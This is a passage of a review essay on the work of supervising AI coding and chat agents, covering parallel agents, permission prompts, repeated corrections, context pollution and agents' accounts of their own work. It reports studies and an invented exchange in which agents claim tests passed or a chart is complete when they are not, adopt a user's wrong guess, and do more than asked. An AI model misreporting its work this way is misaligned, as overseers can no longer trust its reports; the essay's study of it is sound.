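Both answers can be true because the questions measure different things. The workload question compares working with an agent to working without one, while the other measures how hard supervision is as it happens. Suppose a developer needs four hours to write a feature by hand, much of it routine. With an agent, she spends an hour and a half reading a large change she didn't write. She has less work, but that hour and a half is harder than most of the four hours would have been, because the agent took over the easy parts. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that industrial automation can similarly leave people with the hardest part of the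 job, monitoring a system they no longer operate.

This explanation fits the answers, but the survey can't confirm it because it did not record how long each activity took. Developers' impressions of how much work they save can also be wrong.

Agents could make review easier by describing their own work reliably, but 41% of respondents often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which suggests that people may review less when review becomes too demanding.

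People may also fail to count supervision as work. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible participants, and 95 of them completed both. In the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI system, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. The term covers more than review because directing starts before there is any output to check.

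Vella and Blincoe expected more engineers to report spending more time on testing and reviewing. But reviewing was rated only slightly above "about the same", and testing stayed below it. Among those who answered both times, testing averaged 2.77 in April 2025, on a scale from 1 (much less time) to 5 (much more). Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers don't think of judging a suggestion or scanning output for mistakes as "testing" or "code review". That is plausible, but some participants also said that AI had made tests quicker to write, which would lower the testing figure even if they counted all their checking. The questionnaire did not define its task labels and had no category for supervision, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

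The same study found a split similar to the survey's. At both points, 84% said they were more productive with AI, but the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental load or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Most participants were using GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT as they were before today's agents, and the sample did not include people who had given up on such tools.

### Supervising several agents at once

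Waiting for one agent often prompts people to start another. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. The participants had started doing this to fill idle time, and all 14 said it brought extra work.

Part of that work is remembering what each agent is doing. One developer got absorbed in the details of one window and then "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given in another. Developers missed agents' questions and errors more consistently than other signals, and they sometimes came back to a session to find it stuck. Half of the developers kept text files recording each session's decisions and progress, and ten arranged their screens so they could see every agent at a glance.

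Dependencies between tasks also create work. Two agents may make conflicting edits to the same file, or one may need something that the other has not finished. One developer who let agents work on the same code found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Each pair of agents with such a dependency would add a channel in Brooks's formula. Most of the developers avoided the problem by giving agents independent tasks, which is possible only if the project has enough separate parts.

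Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to take over some of this tracking. Its planning screen shows which tasks affect the same file or need another task's output. The program also summarizes each session at different lengths, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for the user.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at their company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes per project for two small app projects, using ParallelPilot for one and only the ordinary Copilot tools for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and project. Each project had six tickets, or written requests for a change, including two that affected the same file and two where one depended on the other.

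| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
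| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

Developers completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. But they did not have to review or merge the code, so the speed figure leaves out the activity that most respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey found demanding. Before using ParallelPilot, they watched a five-minute video about the tool and how to supervise parallel agents. Six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, so some of the benefit may come from the video's advice.

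With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in control. The participants' comments suggest why any gain was small. The dashboard showed them that an agent needed help, but they still had to work out what was wrong and what to say. Some also missed having to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, tedious work that the tool had removed but that had refreshed their memory of the code. One person, who preferred working without ParallelPilot, reported "not thinking as hard" with it.

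### Why some supervision has to stay

The main objection to reducing supervision, as these comments suggest, is that people also keep control of an agent by approving and checking its work. If the agent never asks the user anything and the user never checks its work, the session involves very little meta-work, but the user doesn't know what they have received.

Users can't avoid checking by writing a better plan, because they discover some of what they want only when they see the result. A developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan compresses the user's intent and that the agent fills the gaps with guesses, which become visible only at review. The housing researcher had no reason to think about column names until the agent changed them. Checking also keeps people familiar enough with the work to correct it later. To keep that familiarity, some developers on Reddit still wrote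 the trickiest parts of a program themselves. Users also need some grounds for vouching for the result, because they remain answerable for it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

This is a good argument for reviewing results but a weaker one for approving every action. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers mostly step in to keep the agent on the right task, and permission prompts do little to help with that.

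*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, makes the same distinction. An agent can respect every permission boundary and still do more than the task called for. After a refusal, it normally looks for another way to reach its goal, which is unhelpful if the user objected to the goal and not just the action. The housing researcher approved a request to run a script. She had no objection to the agent running scripts, and nothing in the prompt showed that this one would misread the dates.

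### Approving out of habit

Permission prompts are not good at stopping dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because someone who reads every request will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless.

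Anthropic hired a research vendor to test how well people catch dangerous commands in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model decides whether to block each action, caught 89% of the same commands.

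Anthropic had a stake in this result, since the article announced that the automated check would replace most prompts by default. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own projects. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still approve most of them.

The prompts are part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line, while file edits and plans get fuller displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Some users in that study had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session.

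Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, looked more closely at four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

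Reviewing can also become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to accept before they become part of a project. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents' work was good. The study's conclusions do not cover whether more faults got through, so the figures show less visible scrutiny but not necessarily worse decisions.

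New users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted in The Greek Courier, reports that interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic sees these changes as a shift in strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong.

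Another, simpler reason may be that experienced users give the agent longer jobs, so each turn gives them more chances to interrupt. Either way, people usually interrupt because they have noticed something, whereas they can approve a prompt without reading it.

Interrupting works only while the user is watching. Someone who switches off approvals and does something else can only review the result at the end, which is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or sent an email. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with other safeguards, and found none. A person or program therefore still needs to check irreversible actions beforehand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

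Merging forty spreadsheets carries little of this risk as long as the original files are left unchanged. The housing researcher would lose almost nothing if the agent ran its script without asking her. But she still needs to check the merged dates, because that is how she found the error.

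## Correcting the agent and why corrections repeat

Users who check an agent's work often find something to correct. The housing researcher made two corrections, and each took one message. Other corrections take many messages or never succeed, partly because the user's message leaves something out and partly because the agent's mistake is still in its context.

### The steps of a repair

Conversation analysts, who study how people organize talk, call the process of pointing out and fixing a misunderstanding or error "repair." It starts from a trouble source, the thing that caused the difficulty, such as an ambiguous word. One person initiates the repair by signalling that something is wrong, and the same person or another executes it by correcting or clarifying. Speakers generally prefer to fix their own mistakes, so a listener who asks "Tuesday?" often gets the right day without having to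 supply it.

A user who corrects an agent is usually making what conversation analysts call a third-position repair. The user asks for something, the agent's response shows how it understood the request, and the user clarifies after seeing the misunderstanding. The housing researcher's request caused the misunderstanding because it left out the American date convention. Her next message explained the convention and gave the agent everything it needed to fix the problem, so the next merge had the right dates. The tidied column names were a new mistake, not a failure of this correction.

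Suppose she had noticed the wrong dates but not their cause, and had written, "Some of the dates are wrong, please fix them." A careful agent might compare the dates with the file names and find the problem. Another might decide that she disliked the format and rewrite 04/01/2025 as 2025-01-04, which is still the wrong date. If she then writes that the dates are still wrong and asks it to be more careful, the agent learns only that its last guess failed, so it tries something else, perhaps looking for blank cells. After three rounds, the context contains three tables with the same misread dates, along with three versions of her complaint.

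*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation. The user corrected it repeatedly, but it never checked its assumption before editing again. A model rated the session's success at 10 out of 100.

### What models do when the user only expresses doubt

The least informative way to start a repair is to ask whether the other party is sure. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested this on five models, using 2,511 maths problems that had a definite answer and 2,600 that had none. After each response, the model received one of three follow-ups: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted in it, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong. The table shows the results for the problems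 that had an answer, with ranges covering the different follow-ups.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it put right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also changed many of its right answers. Since 95% of its first answers were right, most of the answers it changed must have been right to begin with. The right-hand column covers few problems for the stronger models because they made few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only about 50 of these problems wrong.

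The problems with no answer are more like an incomplete brief. No model handled more than 45% of them properly at first, and in most of the other cases the models gave a number. When the follow-up suggested 36, every model except GPT-4o became more likely to give that answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 1,127 times on these problems. An agent may therefore repeat a user's guess about the cause of an error, whether or not the guess is right.

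These models are old, and a current agent would make fewer mistakes on school maths. But none of the follow-ups contained information about the problem. If the user adds nothing, even a much better model can only recheck its work, which won't reveal a fact that was never in the context.

### Why the same mistake comes back

Even a correction that supplies the missing fact can fail, because it adds a message to the context without removing the answer it corrects. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) calls the result context pollution, a build-up of outdated or contradictory material that keeps influencing the model after the user's intent has changed. The correction may still be in the context alongside the mistake, though the failure can look to the user like the forgetting that people complained about in Sharma and colleagues' interviews.

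Research on this problem largely goes back to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). The study took tasks that models could do well from one complete instruction, split each instruction into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing facts, answer too early, and then rely too heavily on those early answers.

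Laban and Hayashi also tried restating everything at the end of the conversation, which helps separate the effect of the old answers from the effect of scattered information. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got all the pieces as a list in a single message and 59.1% when it got them one at a time. When the user followed the piecemeal conversation with a message restating every piece, the model scored 76.6%. That message contained the same facts as the list, so the conversation before it apparently lowered the model's score by about 14 points.

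Newer models still have the problem. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) repeated this kind of test in November 2026 with GPT-5.4 mini and 107 database tasks. The model got 56.1% right with the whole conversation in its context, and 69.2% with its earlier answers removed and only the user's messages left.

Similar errors occur in ordinary conversations, where nobody has split up the instructions on purpose. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 729 responses within 150 real chatbot conversations. A second model found context pollution in 14.3% of them. In the most common form, "intent override", the model kept something from an earlier response even though the user had corrected it or asked for something new. Other responses reused old code or repeated an invented fact. In one conversation,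 a user asked for code that used one method of analysis, then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the responses. All 96 errors they retested, from the three most common categories, disappeared. The setup partly guaranteed this result, since a model can't reuse code that is no longer there. But it suggests that the content of the old answers, and not just the length of the conversation, caused these errors.

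Repeated failures seem to make further failures more likely. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them, then posed the same problem again. On multiple-choice questions, three small models lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and between 24% and 62% after five. Three much larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost an average of 37% on problems about shapes when the conversation contained earlier mistakes. In a test of seven smaller models, most wrong choices after five or more planted mistakes repeated the planted answer. Being able to solve a problem in a fresh conversation gave a model little protection.

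The simulated user in those experiments never said that an answer was wrong, so the experiments don't show what happens after a user corrects the model. They are closer to a user rewording a request, where the model gets the task again with its failed attempts but no new information.

Rewording a correction can work if the new wording states what the old wording left out. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the performance drop that Laban and Hayashi found to a gap between what the user means and how the model reads it. Adding a separate component that rewrites the user's input to make the real goal explicit recovered much of the lost performance. Changing "Some of the dates are wrong" to "please get the dates right this time" does not help, because neither says which dates are wrong.

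Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation and put all the information in the first message. This removes the old answers, but with an agent it also removes useful work. *Agentic Context Management* includes a test with simulated customer-support calls, in which an agent has to run diagnostic tools to solve a phone problem. Three models solved between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history, but none with their own turns removed, because they lost the result of each check and kept repeating the checks. Starting over may also leave the mistake in place. If the agent has saved the badly merged table, an agent in a new session may read that file and trust its dates.

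Most of an agent's earlier output may be harmless. The same researchers removed 111 passages, one at a time, from 30 conversations and measured how the final answer changed. The average effect was close to zero, but a few passages made a large difference. If someone can find the one wrong assumption, replacing it would therefore be better than deleting everything.

### Friction in 249,834 chatbot conversations

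These experiments can't show how often people run into trouble or what they do about it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest study of these questions. It covers a random sample of 249,834 conversations from consumer use of the Claude.ai chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions and category definitions, and Anthropic applied them with Clio, a tool in which a model labels each conversation and reports only totals for groups of similar ones. The researchers did not see the conversations.

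They defined friction as anything in a conversation that slowed the user's progress towards a goal, such as a vague request, a wrong answer or a round of clarification. It occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. Its causes break down as follows:

- **Both sides (42.0%):** the user left something out and the model then misread the request.
- **The model (38.6%):** mostly it couldn't do what the user wanted, or it made something up.
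- **The user (19.4%):** nearly always by leaving something out.

An incomplete request contributed to the friction in about 61% of the conversations that had any, though in most of those the model's misreading also contributed.

Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Most often, in about half of them, users corrected the model or supplied what was missing. In another 22.3%, they reworded or repeated the request. Fewer than 1% started again within the same conversation, but the data can't show how many people gave up and opened a new one.

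The labelling model also classified the friction as productive (it led to clarification, refinement or learning), unproductive (it led to confusion, delay or failure) or mixed.

| What the user did | Productive | Unproductive |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% | Not given |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% | Not given |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% | Not given |
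| Probed for a misunderstanding, all methods | 67.1% | Not given |
| Repaired the problem directly, all methods | 61.8% | Not given |
| Changed the wording of the request | Not given | 19.8% |
| Reworded the request after removing an image | Not given | 40.4% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that rewording a request without changing its substance works less well than other responses. A challenge may work better because it identifies the source of the trouble. If the researcher writes, "You're assuming that every office puts the day first," she points out the mistaken assumption, even if she doesn't say what the right convention is. Asking again for the dates to be fixed, more politely or more forcefully, doesn't point it out.

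The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. The paper gives the productive share for challenges and the unproductive share for rewording, so readers can't compare the two directly. People who challenge a model's reasoning may know more about the subject, or have an easier problem, than people who only reword their request. And since clarification counts as productive, a challenge that prompted a clear explanation could be counted as productive even if the user never got the result they wanted.

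The labels are also uncertain. To test each set of categories, the researchers labelled ten conversations from another dataset by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The two agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers revised the instructions until the model got all ten right, which doesn't show how well it would do on conversations it hadn't seen. They could not check its labels on the Claude.ai data. The data also exclude Anthropic's agentic products, such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The finding that half of conversations involve friction therefore applies to chatbots and may not hold for agents.

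### Pushback in coding sessions

SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who installed a program that records their work with coding agents and who publish the logs with their code. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The program also links each session to the developer's commits, which are the changes they save to a project's history.

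Baumann and colleagues measured pushback, meaning user turns that correct the agent's output, reject it, or report a failure. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The rates were similar whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or none of it, and they changed little between January and September.

Most sessions nevertheless seem to have gone fairly well. A model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits, and people deleted most of the rest. Only 44.3% survived in the first version of the dataset, from April. But that version had less than a third as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so the increase may not mean that agents improved.

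Frequent pushback is compatible with high success ratings. The dataset averages about 13 user messages per session, which at the overall rate would include about six instances of pushback. A developer can object six times and still finish with working code, perhaps because of the objections. Long sessions also contribute more turns to the pushback rate but count only once each in the success figures. The model that rated the sessions was instructed to give a lot of weight to how a session ended. It was also instructed to mark down sessions in which the user had to repeat a correction, but a session with a difficult middle and a good ending could still score well.

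Pushback is also a broader category than agent error, because it includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", even if the agent had done exactly what the user asked. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. Its instructions were to lean towards pushback when it was unsure about a message that contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

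The success figures are probably too high, because when developers abandon everything an agent has done, they have nothing to commit and the session may never enter the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and were scored as zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

The dataset's users are also unusual because they are early adopters of a new logging tool and work on public projects. About 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own repository. The most common type of user was what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and gives precise technical corrections. Someone who knows less about programming might push back less often because they don't notice the agent's mistakes.

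### When a correction is useful

An agent's avoidable mistakes waste the user's time, but not every correction results from one. Shao and colleagues found that 33.0% of the topics in their study had a lot of friction and a high share of productive friction. These topics, which included debugging software, developing hardware, creating a brand and making music, accounted for 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. In such work, neither the user nor the agent may know the answer at the start. Someone who rejects a proposed logo may discover why it is wrong for the company, and a failed fix can rule out one cause of a bug. This resembles Larsen-Ledet's productive articulation, except that the user develops the idea by reacting to a result instead of by writing the request.

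Some evidence also suggests that people aren't put off by a problem the system acknowledges and fixes. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates, written between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, while frustration and having to revise prompts predicted that students would stop. The group was small and used much weaker models than today's, and using a chatbot more doesn't mean that it did the work well. But the difference between problems the system helped to fix and those students had to manage alone fits the results from Claude.ai.

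Suppose the housing researcher had got her chart, seen that newly built flats were pulling up the averages, and asked the agent to show them separately. The SWE-chat labeller might well have counted her request as pushback, even though it could have been the most useful message of the session. It would also have counted a third message saying the dates were still wrong, which would have given the agent almost no new information.

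## How a session becomes a discussion of the agent itself

Users usually correct something in the result, such as a wrong date or a renamed column. When the same mistake comes back, a user may start asking about the agent instead. The user and agent can then exchange several messages without changing the result.

### A constructed exchange

This example is invented. A week after the merge, the housing researcher opens a new session to get the chart she never received. One of the districts is Eastgate, where landlords leave the floor-area column blank. She doesn't know that the agent's script deletes every row with a blank cell.

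In her first message, she asks for a chart of median rents by district. The agent runs its script and delivers a chart without Eastgate. She writes in her second message, "This is wrong, Eastgate is missing." The agent adds Eastgate's figures by hand and says the problem is fixed. In her third, she asks it to start the vertical axis at zero. The agent reruns the script, which deletes Eastgate again, and tells her the chart is complete.

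Her fourth message is "Eastgate is gone again. Why do you keep doing this?" The agent apologizes, says it focused on the layout and neglected completeness, and promises to check every district from now on. In her fifth, she writes, "You told me it was complete. Did you even look at it?" The agent admits that it never opened the image, apologizes again and adds two paragraphs on the importance of verification. In her sixth, she asks why she should believe it next time. The agent agrees that her doubts are reasonable and offers a five-point checklist. Her seventh is "Fine, save that. Where were we?" The agent saves the checklist and tells her the chart is ready to use, although Eastgate is still missing.

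### How the subject changes

The second message is an ordinary correction that names something missing from the chart. The fourth begins the same way but ends by asking about the agent's conduct. The question is reasonable, because a fault that appears twice probably has a single cause, in this case a line in the script. But she has asked about the agent, so it responds with an apology, an explanation and a promise, none of which changes the script.

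The response also gives her more to judge than the chart. She now has to decide whether the agent really neglected completeness for the sake of the layout, and whether it will keep its promise. She can't check either, so she asks more questions, and the answers contain more claims she can't check. By her sixth message she is asking whether she can believe the agent at all.

Meanwhile, the context fills with talk about attention, verification and trust. The experiments on context pollution mainly tested wrong answers, not apologies, so they don't show whether such talk makes an agent's later work worse. But this talk includes a false statement about the cause of the fault, which the agent may build on later. It also becomes unclear what still needs to be done. The agent has apologized for the missing district and promised to check for it, but it has never put the district back, and it wrote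 its last message as if the matter were settled.

Agents can also mistake a "why" question for an instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a developer who asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

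An agent explains its mistake the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the context. In the exchange, the real cause was in the script, which the agent could have opened. Models learn from what people write, and "I concentrated on the layout" is the sort of reason people give for an oversight. It would fit a misspelt title or a wrong total just as well, so it doesn't help anyone find the fault. "The script deletes rows with blank cells" could also have been wrong, but the researcher could have tested it by removing that line and rerunning the script.

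Two studies from 2023, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, found that the reasoning a model states can differ from the process that produced its answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites both. The studies used much weaker models than today's, and neither examined agents explaining their errors to a user. Still, an explanation that an agent gives several turns after a mistake seems unlikely to be more reliable than reasoning it gives along with an answer.

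The wording of the question can affect the explanation too. An agent may repeat a user's guess, so it may answer yes to "Were you rushing?" whether or not it was.

Even someone who reads the whole conversation often can't tell why an agent went wrong. Tang and colleagues used a model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 coding sessions in which a developer's objection revealed a breakdown. The model could not identify a cause in 26.9% of all episodes, or in about 48% of those in which the agent had misreported its own work. When two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The cause may lie in files or program states that the conversation doesn't record.

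Users need some explanation when an agent gets stuck. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. When this happened, OpenAI's agent Operator generally froze without giving a reason, and many participants blamed incompatible websites, their computer's security settings or themselves. An agent's explanation can at least suggest where to look for the cause, but someone still has to check.

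### What agents report and what they did

In the fifth message, the researcher asked about the agent's report of what it had done. A report like this is easier to check than a reason, because the program that runs the agent's tool calls logs them. If the agent opened the image, the log will include that action.

Agents often give inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues found one in 22.6% of the breakdowns that developers objected to, usually because the agent had claimed success too early. That figure doesn't measure the share of all reports that are wrong. In one case, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were complete, but the developer then got an error because a database column did not exist.

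Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, while breakdowns overall became less frequent. But when Tang and colleagues analysed command-line agents and assistants built into code editors separately, the increase was not significant in either group. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which had more of these errors.

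The problem also occurs outside programming. In early testing for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which included hotel bookings, the most common error was that the agent described one action but carried out another.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' statements with their logs on a much larger scale. They took 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, containing 355,942 tool calls, and extracted each agent's stated plan, its log and its final message. They sorted the steps in all three into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands.

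On average, the final message referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims. Some of this omission is reasonable, because few users would want a report with 59 entries. The final message may also cover only the user's last request, while the log covers the whole session.

The claims checked by hand are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and had not run any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to the project's shared copy, but the log contained no such command. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not connect to an action, a human reader found support in the log for only 36. These claims were harder to match than the rest, so the share of all claims that lack support is unknown. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had hoped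 to estimate that share with a model, but its labels agreed poorly with the human reader's, and it too often labeled the agents' claims as supported.

They also examined whether a report resembles the plan more than the log when the two differ. Let *R*, *P* and *L* be the sequences of action types in the report, plan and log. Their "repair index" is

Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|

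LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in both sequences, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It only reads and edits the file, but reports all three steps. The report then matches the plan on three of its three steps and the log on two. The index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and a positive value means the report fits the plan better than the log.

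The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better than the logs did. But the index tended to be higher when an agent had departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this relationship is built into the formula, because the index can be positive only when the agent has skipped or reordered a step. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, and no report can fit the plan better than the log. The correlation is a good reason to check reports after a change of plan, but it doesn't show that agents try to hide the change. Changing the plan did not predict whether the developer would later alter the agent's code, so it was not a bad sign in itself.

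Checking everything an agent writes is impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees instead monitor the agents and build tools to make their work visible, which the paper calls "meta-work". This narrower sense of the word excludes arguing with an agent about its conduct. The housing researcher doesn't need a monitoring system, because she can open the chart and see whether Eastgate is missing.

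### Drift, loops and ruptures

A session can also go wrong without anyone discussing the agent. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Models first tagged each turn with signals, such as a user repeating a request or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from these tags alone whether each conversation had failed and how. In a test on 10,000 conversations, its judgements about failure agreed with GPT-5.4's 94% of the time.

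Opus found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these, the failure was "invisible": the user gave no sign of noticing a problem. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible. Because each conversation in that test had only one turn, the test can't show whether newer models get into fewer long, unproductive exchanges.

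Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, two of which are easy to confuse with self-referential talk. In "the drift", the conversation loses its connection to the user's goal, for example because the AI adds material on a related topic. In "the death spiral", the user keeps correcting the AI, but it keeps producing much the same output. A third pattern, the rupture, comes from psychotherapy research and is a moment when the relationship between therapist and client becomes strained.

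| Pattern | What the messages are about | What happens to the task | Example with the rent chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential talk | The agent's conduct, reasoning or reliability | It stops while they talk | "Did you even look at it?" |
| Drift | A neighbouring topic or an unrequested addition | Work continues on the wrong thing | The agent starts a forecast of next year's rents |
| Death spiral | The same fault, again and again | Work continues without progress | Five charts in a row lack Eastgate |
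| Rupture | Anything, since the strain may go unstated | It may continue, but with less trust | The researcher stops mentioning errors |

These patterns can overlap. The exchange began to look like a death spiral when Eastgate disappeared for the second time, which prompted the question about the agent. The last few turns also fit the broad definition of drift, since they had little to do with rents. But in typical drift the AI wanders off by itself, whereas here the agent answered what the researcher asked, so an instruction to stay on topic would not have helped much. Drift is also hard for models to identify. Opus and GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 for death spirals but only 0.32 for drift on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

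Other types in the list describe different parts of the exchange. When the agent added Eastgate by hand but left the script unchanged, it made a "partial recovery". If the researcher publishes the last chart without opening it, she falls into a "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the AI presents as certain.

Ruptures are harder to recognize because people don't always complain. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short scenarios in which a user's relationship with a mental-health chatbot becomes strained. Some users confront the chatbot, for instance by complaining, and others withdraw by giving minimal answers or agreeing without meaning it. The researchers asked 22 clinicians and clinical trainees to identify the type of rupture in seven scenarios each, and asked three models to do the same for all 21.

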